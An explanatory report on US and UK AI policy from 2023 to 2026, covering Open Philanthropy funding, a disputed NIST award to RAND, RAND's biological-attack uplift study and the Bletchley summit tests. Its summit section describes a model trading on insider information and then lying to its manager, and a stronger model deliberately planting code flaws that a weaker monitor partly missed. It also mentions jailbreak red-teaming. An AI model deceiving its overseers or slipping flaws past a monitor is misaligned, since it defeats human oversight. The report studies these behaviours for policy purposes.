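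Cruz overstated his case when he wrote that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, because his examples were two wealthy individuals, not companies. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had reportedly used the IPA to fund staff in the White House science office. Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce, according to a March 2024 press report. Their funding still raises fair questions.

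On 13 September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny. Much of the letter complained that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts and that RAND had helped with research on disinformation. On AI, he asked RAND to explain its part in the executive order and name the staff who had advised on it. He also asked which people at RAND had been paid by another organisation for their work there. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) also lists a request for details of meetings. Cruz set a deadline of 27 September.

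Cruz made two important mistakes in his letter to RAND. He described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee, although Matheny had stepped down nine months earlier. He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

RAND does not appear to have published a reply. The Washington Examiner wrote about the July letters again in 2026 but did not mention any answer from the four agencies, and Cruz's office did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Cruz was in the minority in 2024 and could not force anyone to answer. He became the committee's chairman in January 2025, the same month that President Trump revoked the executive order.

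### Ben Buchanan's assignment and Moskovitz's shares

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published details of an earlier IPA assignment, obtained through a freedom of information request. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, who worked at the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan during that time to help with AI policy. Buchanan had been a senior researcher at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Matheny had founded.

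Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university for both every month. His connection to Open Philanthropy was through his previous workplace, CSET. The foundation had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding.

Buchanan later played a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The Examiner connected this to Anthropic, which urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep the restrictions, and to Moskovitz's investment in the company. The connection is weak, because Anthropic was a new company without a public product when Buchanan joined the White House, and it sent the letter years later. There were also obvious national security reasons to restrict the chips.

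Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had carefully followed the law and the ethics rules and had been accountable only to Biden and his senior staff. He added that Congress had created the programme to bring technical academics into government, and that Biden and Trump had both used it to hire AI experts. Nothing in the published documents contradicts him.

The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. This probably explains Open Philanthropy's influence better than secret instructions do. A foundation that pays for research centres and fellowships helps decide which experts have the time, training and contacts to enter government. Those experts can then give honest advice that happens to match the foundation's views. Conflict-of-interest rules can do little about this, because there may be no private interest to declare.

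Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He could no longer profit personally if a policy helped Anthropic. But as long as the charity keeps the shares, it will have more money to give away when the company's value rises, so his philanthropy is still financially linked to AI policy.

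## Awarding research money: NIST, RAND and the complaint from Congress

RAND took money from Open Philanthropy and helped draft the executive order that gave NIST its AI testing duties. In December 2023 Politico reported that NIST planned to give RAND a research award connected with the new US AI Safety Institute. If the report was right, RAND stood to earn money from a programme it had helped the White House design. Members of Congress from both parties had just complained to NIST that the agency had announced no competition for such awards, though they did not name RAND. They also doubted the quality of much AI safety research. RAND does not appear to have received an award.

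### The plan and the letter

The House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, heard about the plan from NIST's own staff. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, described the early events to Politico for *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*:

- 2 November 2023: NIST staff told committee staff that the agency intended to make AI safety research grants to two outside groups. Vaughan said there was no apparent competition, public posting or notice of funding.
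- 17 November: NIST held a public listening session about the institute and did not mention the grants.
- 11 December: NIST briefed congressional staff and again did not mention them.
- 14 December: six members of the committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio.

On 2 November, NIST also began inviting organisations to join a research consortium for the institute, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), which misprint the year as 2024. The invitation was open to everyone, and members would get no money from NIST for their work. NIST told Congress privately about the paid work on the same day.

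Three Republicans and three Democrats signed the letter. Lucas and Zoe Lofgren led their parties on the full committee, and the other four led them on its research and investigations subcommittees (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). Because both parties signed, the complaint was harder to dismiss as party politics than Senator Cruz's letters the following year. The signatories were not trying to stop the institute, and in February 2024 three of them, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined a request for an extra $10 million to set it up (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

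In their letter, the six members complained that NIST had been too secretive and had announced no competition for the grants. They also criticized the research NIST might fund, writing that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and did not improve through criticism from outside experts. They added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions, and that outside groups often kept their methods secret or gave no evidence for their claims. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* adds that they worried about paying for evaluation methods that lacked validity, meaning they did not measure what they were supposed to measure.

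The lawmakers asked NIST to brief them on how the institute would award and use its funds. They also expected it to hold AI safety researchers to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

An open competition would have answered the first complaint, but not necessarily the second, about the weakness of the field. If the whole field was as weak as the letter suggested, the winner would have been weak too, and NIST would have had trouble finding independent experts to judge the applications. But NIST could not wait for the field to mature, because the executive order had set it a deadline. Improving poor measurement was also a large part of its job as a measurement agency.

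One of Politico's anonymous sources went further than the committee, saying that people worried about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) used no benchmarks. That was too sweeping, since ARC Evals had already tested its agents on a fixed set of tasks.

### How strong the evidence about RAND is

Politico named RAND based on accounts from two people who knew about the plan, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. The policy professional worked in the industry whose models NIST was preparing to test, and was openly critical of RAND's funding. This is a reason to want confirmation, which Politico did not get, but not a reason to disbelieve the story. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was one of the two groups, and nobody identified the other. RAND did not answer Politico's questions, and NIST's spokesperson would not say whether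 its staff had mentioned RAND on 2 November.

The letter's one indirect clue is a footnote in which the members cited a recent RAND report on AI and biological attacks as an example of research without academic peer review. They may have picked it because they knew RAND was likely to get the money, but it would have served as an example even if they hadn't known.

NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". This does not contradict Vaughan, because NIST could have intended in early November to pay two groups and still not have made a formal decision six weeks later. It might also have changed its mind after the letter arrived.

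NIST promised to reply to the committee "through the appropriate channels", according to a Wired report reposted by AIPressRoom. On 19 December, five days after the letter, NIST publicly asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models. Wired could not determine whether the letter prompted the request. Agencies can rarely prepare such a request in five days, so NIST had probably planned it before the letter arrived.

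### Whether RAND got the money

US agencies must publish their grants and contracts in a public spending database, including those they award without competition. For example, HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contract records, lists a Department of Homeland Security order to RAND as "Not Competed". A sizeable award from NIST should have left a similar public record.

RAND's accounts show no sign of an award from NIST. Its *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* (2026) lists what it spent under federal grants and cost-reimbursement contracts in the year to 30 September 2025. Of the $323 million total, about $1.7 million came from the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, all of it through programmes of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. RAND also recorded about $2.9 million under IPA agreements, none of it from Commerce.

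NIST may still have made a small or short award, because these accounts leave out fixed-price contracts and any grant that RAND had finished spending by September 2024. But a research partnership of the kind Politico described would normally last longer than a few months, so the most likely explanation is that NIST never made the award.

The letter or a shortage of money may have stopped it. In May 2024 Locascio told a House hearing that NIST was spending $6 million on the entire institute, according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*. She said it would be "very, very tough" to keep developing guidelines and evaluating models without more money. Two substantial research grants would have taken a large share of that budget.

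### The legal routes open to NIST

What NIST had to do before paying RAND depended on the kind of agreement it used. The main choices in 2023 were:

| Route | What it is for | Can NIST pay the partner? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive grant | Research that serves a public purpose | Yes | A call for applications, then the award |
| Non-competitive grant | The same, with a recipient the agency picks itself | Yes | The award, usually without an earlier call |
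| Contract | Goods or services for the government's own use | Yes | Usually a notice and then the award; without competition, the agency's reasons as well |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | Joint research with a federal laboratory | No, though NIST can contribute staff and equipment | Whatever NIST chooses to announce, since it has no general duty to publish the agreement |

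US law is meant to "maximize" competition for contracts but only to "encourage" it for grants. Under the contracting rules in force in 2023, an agency could skip open competition for a few listed reasons, such as having only one capable supplier or an urgent need where delay would cause serious harm. A lack of planning did not count as a valid reason. The agency normally had to publish its reasons within 14 days of the award, or 30 days in urgent cases.

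Vaughan called the planned awards grants. But NIST's fiscal 2024 call for applications, *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs*, states that a grant should not be used mainly to obtain something for the government's direct use. If NIST wanted RAND to build tests for the institute to run, it should have used a contract, which has stricter rules on competition. It could use a grant, and choose the recipient much more freely, if RAND was to do research for the whole field. Neither NIST nor RAND said publicly what the work would be, so outsiders could not tell which rules applied.

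That same call also offered NIST an easy way to avoid the complaint, because RAND could have applied under the published terms like anyone else. The call was open to universities, companies, nonprofits and foreign governments, and one of its programmes listed AI among the subjects it could fund. The scheme had already funded similar work. NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) FY2020 Financial Assistance Awards* includes $249,620 to Stanford for a project called "A Taxonomy of AI Risk".

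This would have been a fairly weak form of competition, because NIST considers applications to the scheme as they arrive and RAND might not have faced a direct rival. But other groups would have known that money was available and had the same chance to apply for it.

### The consortium, Carnegie Mellon and MITRE

NIST's later dealings with outside organisations show how much the routes differ in practice:

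| | Consortium | Carnegie Mellon University | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | 24 September 2024 | 22 December 2025 |
| Money from NIST | None | $6 million | $20 million |
| Type of agreement | CRADA | Grant | For at least one of two centres, an order under an existing contract |
| Who could seek the work | Any organisation with something relevant to contribute | Any organisation outside the federal government | For that order, MITRE as the contract holder |
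| Purpose | Shared work on measuring and managing AI risks | Research on methods for evaluating AI | AI tools for manufacturing and for protecting critical infrastructure |

The consortium was the most open of the three. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest by 15 January 2024, and the organisations it selected had to sign a CRADA. When NIST relaunched the consortium in 2026 with a broader remit, it said it would admit, on a first-come, first-served basis, organisations that sent complete letters. This does little harm when no money is involved, though it would be a bad way to award grants. Members contribute their own time, which large companies can spare more easily than small research groups.

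The award to Carnegie Mellon came closest to what the committee had wanted. NIST made it through the Measurement Science and Engineering scheme and announced the amount, recipient and purpose together, but did not say how many others had applied. The university would set up a centre to develop metrics, tools and procedures for evaluating AI systems. The centre supports NIST's AI Innovation Lab, which works on general AI measurement, and the announcement does not mention the AI Safety Institute. The award is a model for how NIST could have funded RAND, but it did not replace the reported RAND award.

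MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, got more than three times as much money by a less open route. NIST gave it $20 million for two centres that would develop AI tools and encourage industry to use them. The award built on MITRE's existing work running NIST's cybersecurity research centre (MITRE, 2025). MITRE had run that centre since 2014, and NIST had renewed the arrangement in October 2024 for another five years (MITRE, 2024).

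NIST had set up the original deal as an indefinite-delivery contract, in which an agency agrees general terms with a supplier once and then places orders as needs arise. The order for the critical infrastructure centre was worth $9.885 million over one year, enough for an estimated 52 full-time staff, according to HigherGov. The record describes the order as "Full And Open Competition" but gives the number of bidders as "Not Applicable". The competition label probably refers to the parent contract, whose number dates it to 2014.

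Nothing about this looks improper, and it lets work start quickly. But bidders for a cybersecurity contract in 2014 could not have known that the winner would be running an AI centre 11 years later, so the old competition is little evidence of whether MITRE was the best choice for the new job. The public also heard late, as NIST's announcement came more than seven weeks after the order's start date of 30 October 2025.

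### How NIST bought AI tests in 2025

NIST held a public competition for work closer to what RAND might have done. In April 2025 it sought suppliers to help test whether frontier models could assist with chemical or biological weapons. NIST's *DEVELOP EVALUATIONS AND BENCHMARKS FOR ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES* describes what the agency needed, the type of agreement and how it would choose suppliers. The agency answered bidders' questions and amended the request four times.

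NIST chose five suppliers on 14 August: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) gives a ceiling of $3 million and a first term of one year, with four possible one-year extensions. RAND was not among the winners, and NIST did not publish a list of losing bidders with the award. With five suppliers, NIST does not have to rely on one organisation's idea of what a dangerous answer looks like.

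NIST ran a narrower contest for tests of hacking skills. In September 2025 it gave the company Analygence an order worth up to $2.1 million to develop tasks for frontier models. HigherGov lists two bids, both from members of a group of small businesses that already held a NIST cybersecurity contract. This kind of contest can be much quicker because the agency has already vetted the bidders, but it excludes specialists outside the group.

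### Whether urgency could justify skipping competition

In November 2023, NIST had until late July 2024 to produce its red-teaming guidelines. Few organisations had studied how advanced AI might help someone build a weapon. If NIST already knew which ones had, months of paperwork might have led to the same choices.

That paperwork can take months. In the 2025 competition, NIST took 19 weeks to get from a published request to a choice of suppliers, about as long as Ian Hogarth had between his appointment and the Bletchley summit. By then it had agreed terms with the five suppliers but still had to order the actual work. The 19 weeks also exclude the time officials spent preparing the request.

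But NIST had more time than Hogarth. A competition that opened on 2 November 2023 and ran at the 2025 pace would have finished in mid-March 2024, 19 weeks before the deadline. That would have been tight, though some of the delay in 2025 may have come from cost-cutting approvals that were not required in 2023. NIST could also have asked for short proposals and given bidders a month to reply.

The committee members also answered the argument from urgency by writing that developing new sets of tests "could itself take years". If so, saving four months at the start would make little difference to the finished product, while choosing the wrong partner could waste much more time. But a long job is also a good reason to start early. NIST could have started early and still chosen its partner carefully by making a small award for the first few months and holding a competition for the rest.

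When NIST invited organisations to join the consortium, its adviser Jacob Taylor argued for openness, saying the institute should be highly interactive because AI was emerging so quickly. NIST received about 600 letters, which suggests that many groups wanted to help. Most probably came from organisations that could not have tested a model for biological risks, but NIST could not know how many could until it asked.

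Urgency is an even weaker excuse for NIST's silence at the November listening session, because telling the audience that it was considering direct awards, and why, would have taken a few minutes and would not have delayed the research. NIST may have kept quiet because it had not made a final decision, and naming two favourites could have put off other applicants, but it could have explained its plans without naming anybody.

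NIST could have defended a small, short-term award without competition if it had published its reasons. RAND was a poor candidate for a private deal, however strong its researchers were, because it had helped draft the order that created the work. An open competition would also have been better for RAND, because critics would have found it much harder to attribute the award to its influence at the White House if it had beaten other applicants on published criteria.

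## Checking borrowed research: the RAND study of AI and biological attacks

When members of the House Science Committee complained to NIST about weak AI safety research, they cited a RAND paper on AI and biological attacks as one example. In 2023, governments badly wanted to know whether AI models made such attacks easier, and few officials could judge an answer for themselves. The paper contained only preliminary findings. RAND published the results of the full experiment in January 2024, after the executive order, the Bletchley summit and the committee's letter.

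### The interim paper of October 2023

Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND published the interim paper on 16 October 2023. They explained how they would test whether language models help people plan an attack, and gave examples of worrying answers models had given so far. In its summary, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, RAND said that AI could generate "concerning text" but that the operational impact was a subject for future research.

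The caveat was easy to miss in RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a newsletter for policy staff sent the next day. RAND presented two of the alarming exchanges first, and only then added that the models might pose no threat beyond the harmful information already online. In the summary accompanying its copy of the page, the reference site Longterm Wiki goes further than RAND did, crediting the models with "actionable planning guidance".

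RAND had not yet shown that the guidance would help anyone. If a would-be attacker can get the same information from a search engine, the chatbot adds little danger, even if its answers are alarming. Measuring the added danger requires a human uplift study, in which only some participants get the chatbot, and the October paper included no results from one.

President Biden signed his executive order two weeks later. RAND staff had helped draft it, but there is no public evidence that the paper changed the order's wording, and the drafting was probably almost finished when the paper came out. An official who read the paper that month could fairly have taken it as a reason to test models for this risk, as the order later required, but not as evidence that the risk had already risen.

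### The completed experiment

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported the results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. The 45 participants were researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that was also a partner of the UK Taskforce. Each team of three played a group of attackers in one of four invented scenarios and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

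The main comparison involved 12 teams. In each scenario, a control team could use only the internet, a second team could also use a language model that RAND called LLM A, and a third could use the internet and a different model, LLM B. RAND did not name the models, which were available in summer 2023. It assigned the teams at random so that any difference in skill between the groups would be due to chance.

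Eight experts then judged how feasible each plan was on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four the practical operation. They sent in first scores, met for two days to hear the reasons behind the lowest and highest ones, and scored again. RAND combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scores 3 on both counts gets a viability of 3. One that scores 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

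| Teams | Number | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both AI groups together | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The teams with AI did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be luck. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%. None of the 12 plans scored as satisfactory.

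The teams' comments help explain the scores. LLM A refused to answer so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but one team thought the time spent checking its answers cancelled out the benefit.

RAND also ran three extra teams. Two had little experience of either biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team, whose members were highly experienced with language models, got the best score of all, 5.24. That score is only limited evidence of a danger from skilled users, because Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's biology score mainly to diligent reading of published research. Only four judges scored the plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND concluded that the choice of team members seemed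 to matter more than access to a model.

The completed experiment should have changed how officials read the interim paper. The AI models did give worrying answers, but RAND found that these generally matched what was already on the internet and gave the teams no measurable advantage. Publishing this finding also counts in RAND's favour, because critics had accused its leaders and its funder, Open Philanthropy, of exaggerating this kind of danger, and the finding gave little support to claims of such a danger.

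### Statistical power

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Suppose a tool doubles people's success rate on a task from 10% to 20%. Researchers who test 20 people with the tool and 20 without it should expect about four successes in the first group and two in the second, a gap that chance alone often produces. They would miss the effect about nine times in ten. To detect it four times in five, they would need roughly 200 people in each group.

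RAND's experiment had 45 participants but only 12 scores in its main comparison, because each team produced one plan. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point but would have needed ten times as many teams to detect one as small as 0.22.

In the study's published figures, the difference of 0.22 points was 0.49 times its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.45 points. With 12 teams, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors in each direction. The models could therefore plausibly have made plans anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Even a real benefit of one point would have been statistically significant only about half the time.

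So the experiment could not rule out a modest benefit. But adding 0.8 to the control group's average gives only 4.3, which still means a plan with several flaws on RAND's scale. It is safer to conclude that the models did not turn these teams into competent attackers than to conclude that the models gave no help.

RAND's publicity blurred this difference. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted its conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and thought it might be an overstatement. OpenAI had run a similar experiment, in which individuals looked for information about a single scenario, and reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. Its researchers had applied a correction that made it harder for a result to count as significant. Walsh notes that the benefit would have been significant without the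 correction.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users want to know. A written driving test, for example, is a good measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road but a poor measure of whether they can park. Officials wanted to know whether AI makes a biological attack more likely to succeed, but RAND measured what experts thought of written plans.

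The most obvious difference between the experiment and a real attack is that nobody in the experiment had to carry out a plan, which Mouton and colleagues expected to be harder than writing one. A model could help someone write a plan but be useless in the laboratory. The participants were also professional researchers playing attackers, and some knew little about earlier attacks.

The models' safeguards could have led readers to underestimate the risk. LLM A's refusals held its users back, so RAND was partly measuring how well one company had trained its model to refuse harmful requests. RAND did not test a model with its safeguards removed, which might have given users more help. It acknowledged these limits, but the short version of the finding that reached most policymakers left them out.

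More teams would have solved the study's lack of statistical power, but not these other problems. Even with a hundred teams, the study would still have measured only how good the plans looked on paper, though much more precisely.

### Peer review and RAND's reply

The House committee objected that the RAND paper had not gone through academic peer review. RAND's spokesperson, Erin Dick, replied that the committee had misrepresented the paper and that it had passed RAND's usual quality checks, including peer review. Her reply appears in an updated version of Politico's story, reposted as *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023).

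Both sides could be right, because they were describing different kinds of review. At an academic journal, an editor who does not work with the authors picks the reviewers and can refuse to publish. RAND arranged its own reviews and published the paper itself.

Mouton and colleagues thank three peer reviewers in the final report. One helped run a RAND research centre, and another was an adjunct RAND researcher who worked at a social media company. The third, Michael Gilmore, used to direct operational testing at the US Department of Defense, and the report lists no RAND post for him. Bruce Hoffman, a Georgetown University professor and RAND adjunct, also gave a detailed review. All four were well qualified, but most had ties to RAND, which published the report. We also can't tell from the list of reviewers how thoroughly RAND had reviewed the October paper.

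The reviewers missed at least one error. The final report gives the share of recorded terrorist attacks that used a biological weapon, 36 of 209,706, as 0.0001%, when the correct figure is about 0.017%. The mistake does not affect the experiment, and journal reviewers also miss errors like this.

The committee was right about the process, but the paper's main weakness was that the results weren't in yet, and no reviewer could have supplied them. The teams were already at work in August 2023, so the letter did not prompt the experiment, but RAND quoted its call for "quantitative metrics, test methods, and accountability tools" as a reason for the research.

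### Human studies in 2025 and 2026

RAND's result applies to the models of summer 2023, and models have improved a lot since. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That test covered the model alone, but later researchers returned to RAND's question of how much a model helps a person.

AI now helps non-experts with written work, which is a change from the earlier result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this figure compares odds rather than probabilities, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with AI would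 be about 54%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly large benefit. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Almost 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, unlike RAND's LLM A teams. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so people who learn to use them well may gain even more.

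Laboratory results have been different so far. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, using harmless tasks to stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. Half of the novices had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models with their safety filters off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

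This trial was also underpowered, despite its size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did get further on most of the intermediate steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

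Specialists had not predicted this result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast was for 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. A government relying on expert advisers would have expected a large effect, which the trial did not find.

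RAND's finding that AI gave no measurable help with planning is therefore out of date for written and computer-based work. The best evidence on laboratory work suggests a modest benefit, but it comes from mid-2025 models, which newer ones have surpassed.

### Checks for an official without specialist staff

An official needs no training in biology to ask most of the useful questions about a study like RAND's:

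- What did the control group have? If there are no results from one, as in October 2023, the official should ask when they are due and hold off on conclusions about the size of the risk.
- How many separate results are there? Reading "45 participants" as 45 results would have made RAND's experiment seem almost four times as large as it was.
- How big an effect could the researchers have missed? They can usually answer this in an email, and the official can then decide whether an effect of that size would matter.
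- What did the participants actually do? If they wrote plans, a headline about attacks goes too far.
- Who were the judges, and did they know which group they were marking? Four of RAND's eight came from RAND or Gryphon Scientific, which had supplied all the participants. In the Active Site trial, the people who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.
- Who paid, and what say did they have? RAND credits "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" without naming a donor. Hong and colleagues name two funders with seats on the advisory board that authorised publication, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. They add that the funders had no authority over the trial's design.
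- Which models did the researchers test, and when? A finding about AI should carry a date for repeating the test, and a year is already a long time to wait.

The first of these would have helped most in October 2023. None of them can show whether the judges scored the biology correctly. To check that, a department could have paid a biologist with no ties to RAND or Gryphon to re-mark a few of the plans, at a tiny fraction of the cost of repeating the experiment.

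## Choosing which risks to test, and who influenced the choice

RAND needed 45 researchers and seven weeks to study one kind of attack. No government could test for every danger that way in 2023, so officials had to choose, and they took advice from people who already had strong views about which dangers mattered most. Critics suspect these advisers also set the priorities. The evidence for this is uneven. Outside evaluators strongly influenced how the UK tested for loss of human control over AI, but both governments would probably have tested whether AI could help with biological and cyber attacks even without them.

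### The risks the two governments listed

The Frontier AI Taskforce opened its September 2023 report by warning that models that write software well could increase cybersecurity threats, and that models that are good at biology could increase biosecurity threats. Seven weeks later, it promised ten-minute summit demonstrations in four areas: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

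Officials chose misuse and loss of control as the summit's two main subjects, according to *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which adds that they did not mean to minimise wider social risks such as misinformation. The UK government's October discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, has sections on bias, disruption to jobs and damage to the information people rely on, so officials knew about these risks and chose to give them less room at the summit.

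In the United States, Executive Order 14110 specified which test results developers had to report until NIST issued its guidance. The list covered help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. It omitted discriminatory outputs, although the order's definition of red-teaming mentions them. Biden addressed discrimination in a separate part of the order, mostly by instructing the agencies that enforce civil rights law.

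Biological weapons and hacking had worried security agencies for decades. Computer worms had also made self-copying software an old problem, but testing a language model for self-copying was new, and ARC Evals was the best-known group doing it. The self-copying entry is therefore better evidence of influence from AI safety researchers than the other three. But it doesn't show that ARC Evals proposed the entry, since anyone could have read about the group's tests in OpenAI's account of GPT-4.

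### What the partners brought to Bletchley

The AI Safety Institute (2024) later described the summit demonstrations and named most of the outside groups behind them:

| Risk area | Outside supplier | Resulting test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Trail of Bits | Experts scored models on tasks from each stage of an attack |
| Weak safeguards | Faculty | Attempts to get past a model's refusals |
| Biology | None named | 101 microbiology questions, which the institute's own team used to compare models |
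| Bias | None named | Stereotypes in generated images, and career advice to invented teenagers |
| Agents acting alone | ARC Evals (METR) | An agent tried to steal a student's password |
| Deception | Apollo Research | A model traded shares in a simulated company |
| Human oversight | Redwood Research | A weaker model checked a stronger model's code for planted flaws |

The three demonstrations on loss of control all came from outside nonprofits. Apollo gave a language model a fictional company's share portfolio to manage and told it that insider trading was illegal. One simulated employee warned that the company might go bankrupt, and another passed on a tip about a coming merger. The model bought the shares 70% of the time, and when its manager asked whether it had used inside information, it often lied. In Redwood's experiment, a stronger model deliberately put flaws in its code, and a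 weaker model missed about half of them.

Each of these groups demonstrated something it already worked on, partly because nobody could have invented a good new test in the eight weeks between the first partnerships and the summit. But this also meant that nonprofits chose the three specific tests used to represent "loss of control", a very broad worry.

The misuse tests were more mixed. Trail of Bits found that models might help a novice with a limited number of hacking tasks, but it had no comparison group of novices without a model, the same gap as in RAND's interim paper. Faculty found that simple prompts broke one model's safeguards immediately, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. The institute's own researchers found that models' accuracy on the microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years.

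The institute did not credit Gryphon Scientific, RAND or Advai with any of the findings it published, though their work may have informed private discussions. Gryphon was to study whether language models could speed up progress in the life sciences, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry members for research*.

The Frontier AI Taskforce meant the demonstrations to persuade as well as inform, hoping they would raise awareness of frontier risks and the need for coordinated action. The AI Safety Institute later acknowledged that they were not robust evaluations and warned that Apollo's example could not show how likely such behaviour was in real use. The ten-minute slots favoured partners with vivid examples, whether or not they had found the most important risks.

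### Attention to social harms

The Taskforce brought in Rumman Chowdhury and the two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project to work on social harms. But by the summit, that project was the only one of 11 partners whose stated task was to study social effects.

The bias tests were some of the most informative at the summit. The AI Safety Institute wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests and asked a language model to act as a friend and recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, but only 13% when they were less affluent. In the second case, it usually suggested becoming a historian. Because only the family background changed, the test isolated its effect better than the Trail of Bits study isolated the effect of AI on hackers.

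The institute also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes, using newer image models. Image quality had improved, but the bias remained. The institute did not say who had designed either test, so outsiders cannot tell whether the secondees' work led to the tests.

The US government backed a much larger exercise in August 2023, when AI companies provided their models for a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a post from the White House science office, Mislove (2023) called it the first event of its kind. Chowdhury's organisation, Humane Intelligence, ran the event with AI Village and SeedAI.

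Each contestant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. They tried to get past the safeguards of eight models in challenges on privacy, false information and social harm (OODA Loop, *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2024). One task was to make a model claim a qualification it could not have, such as a therapist's license.

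More than 2,200 people took part over two and a half days, including 220 community college students. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* gives totals of 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, although its headline gives a higher message count. That is about eight conversations per person and nine messages per conversation.

An exercise like this is good at finding faults that a small professional team would miss. Chowdhury made this argument in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses*, saying that a public event brings in more varied perspectives. But such an exercise is a poor way to measure how common the faults are, because the contestants were trying to cause them and most users are not.

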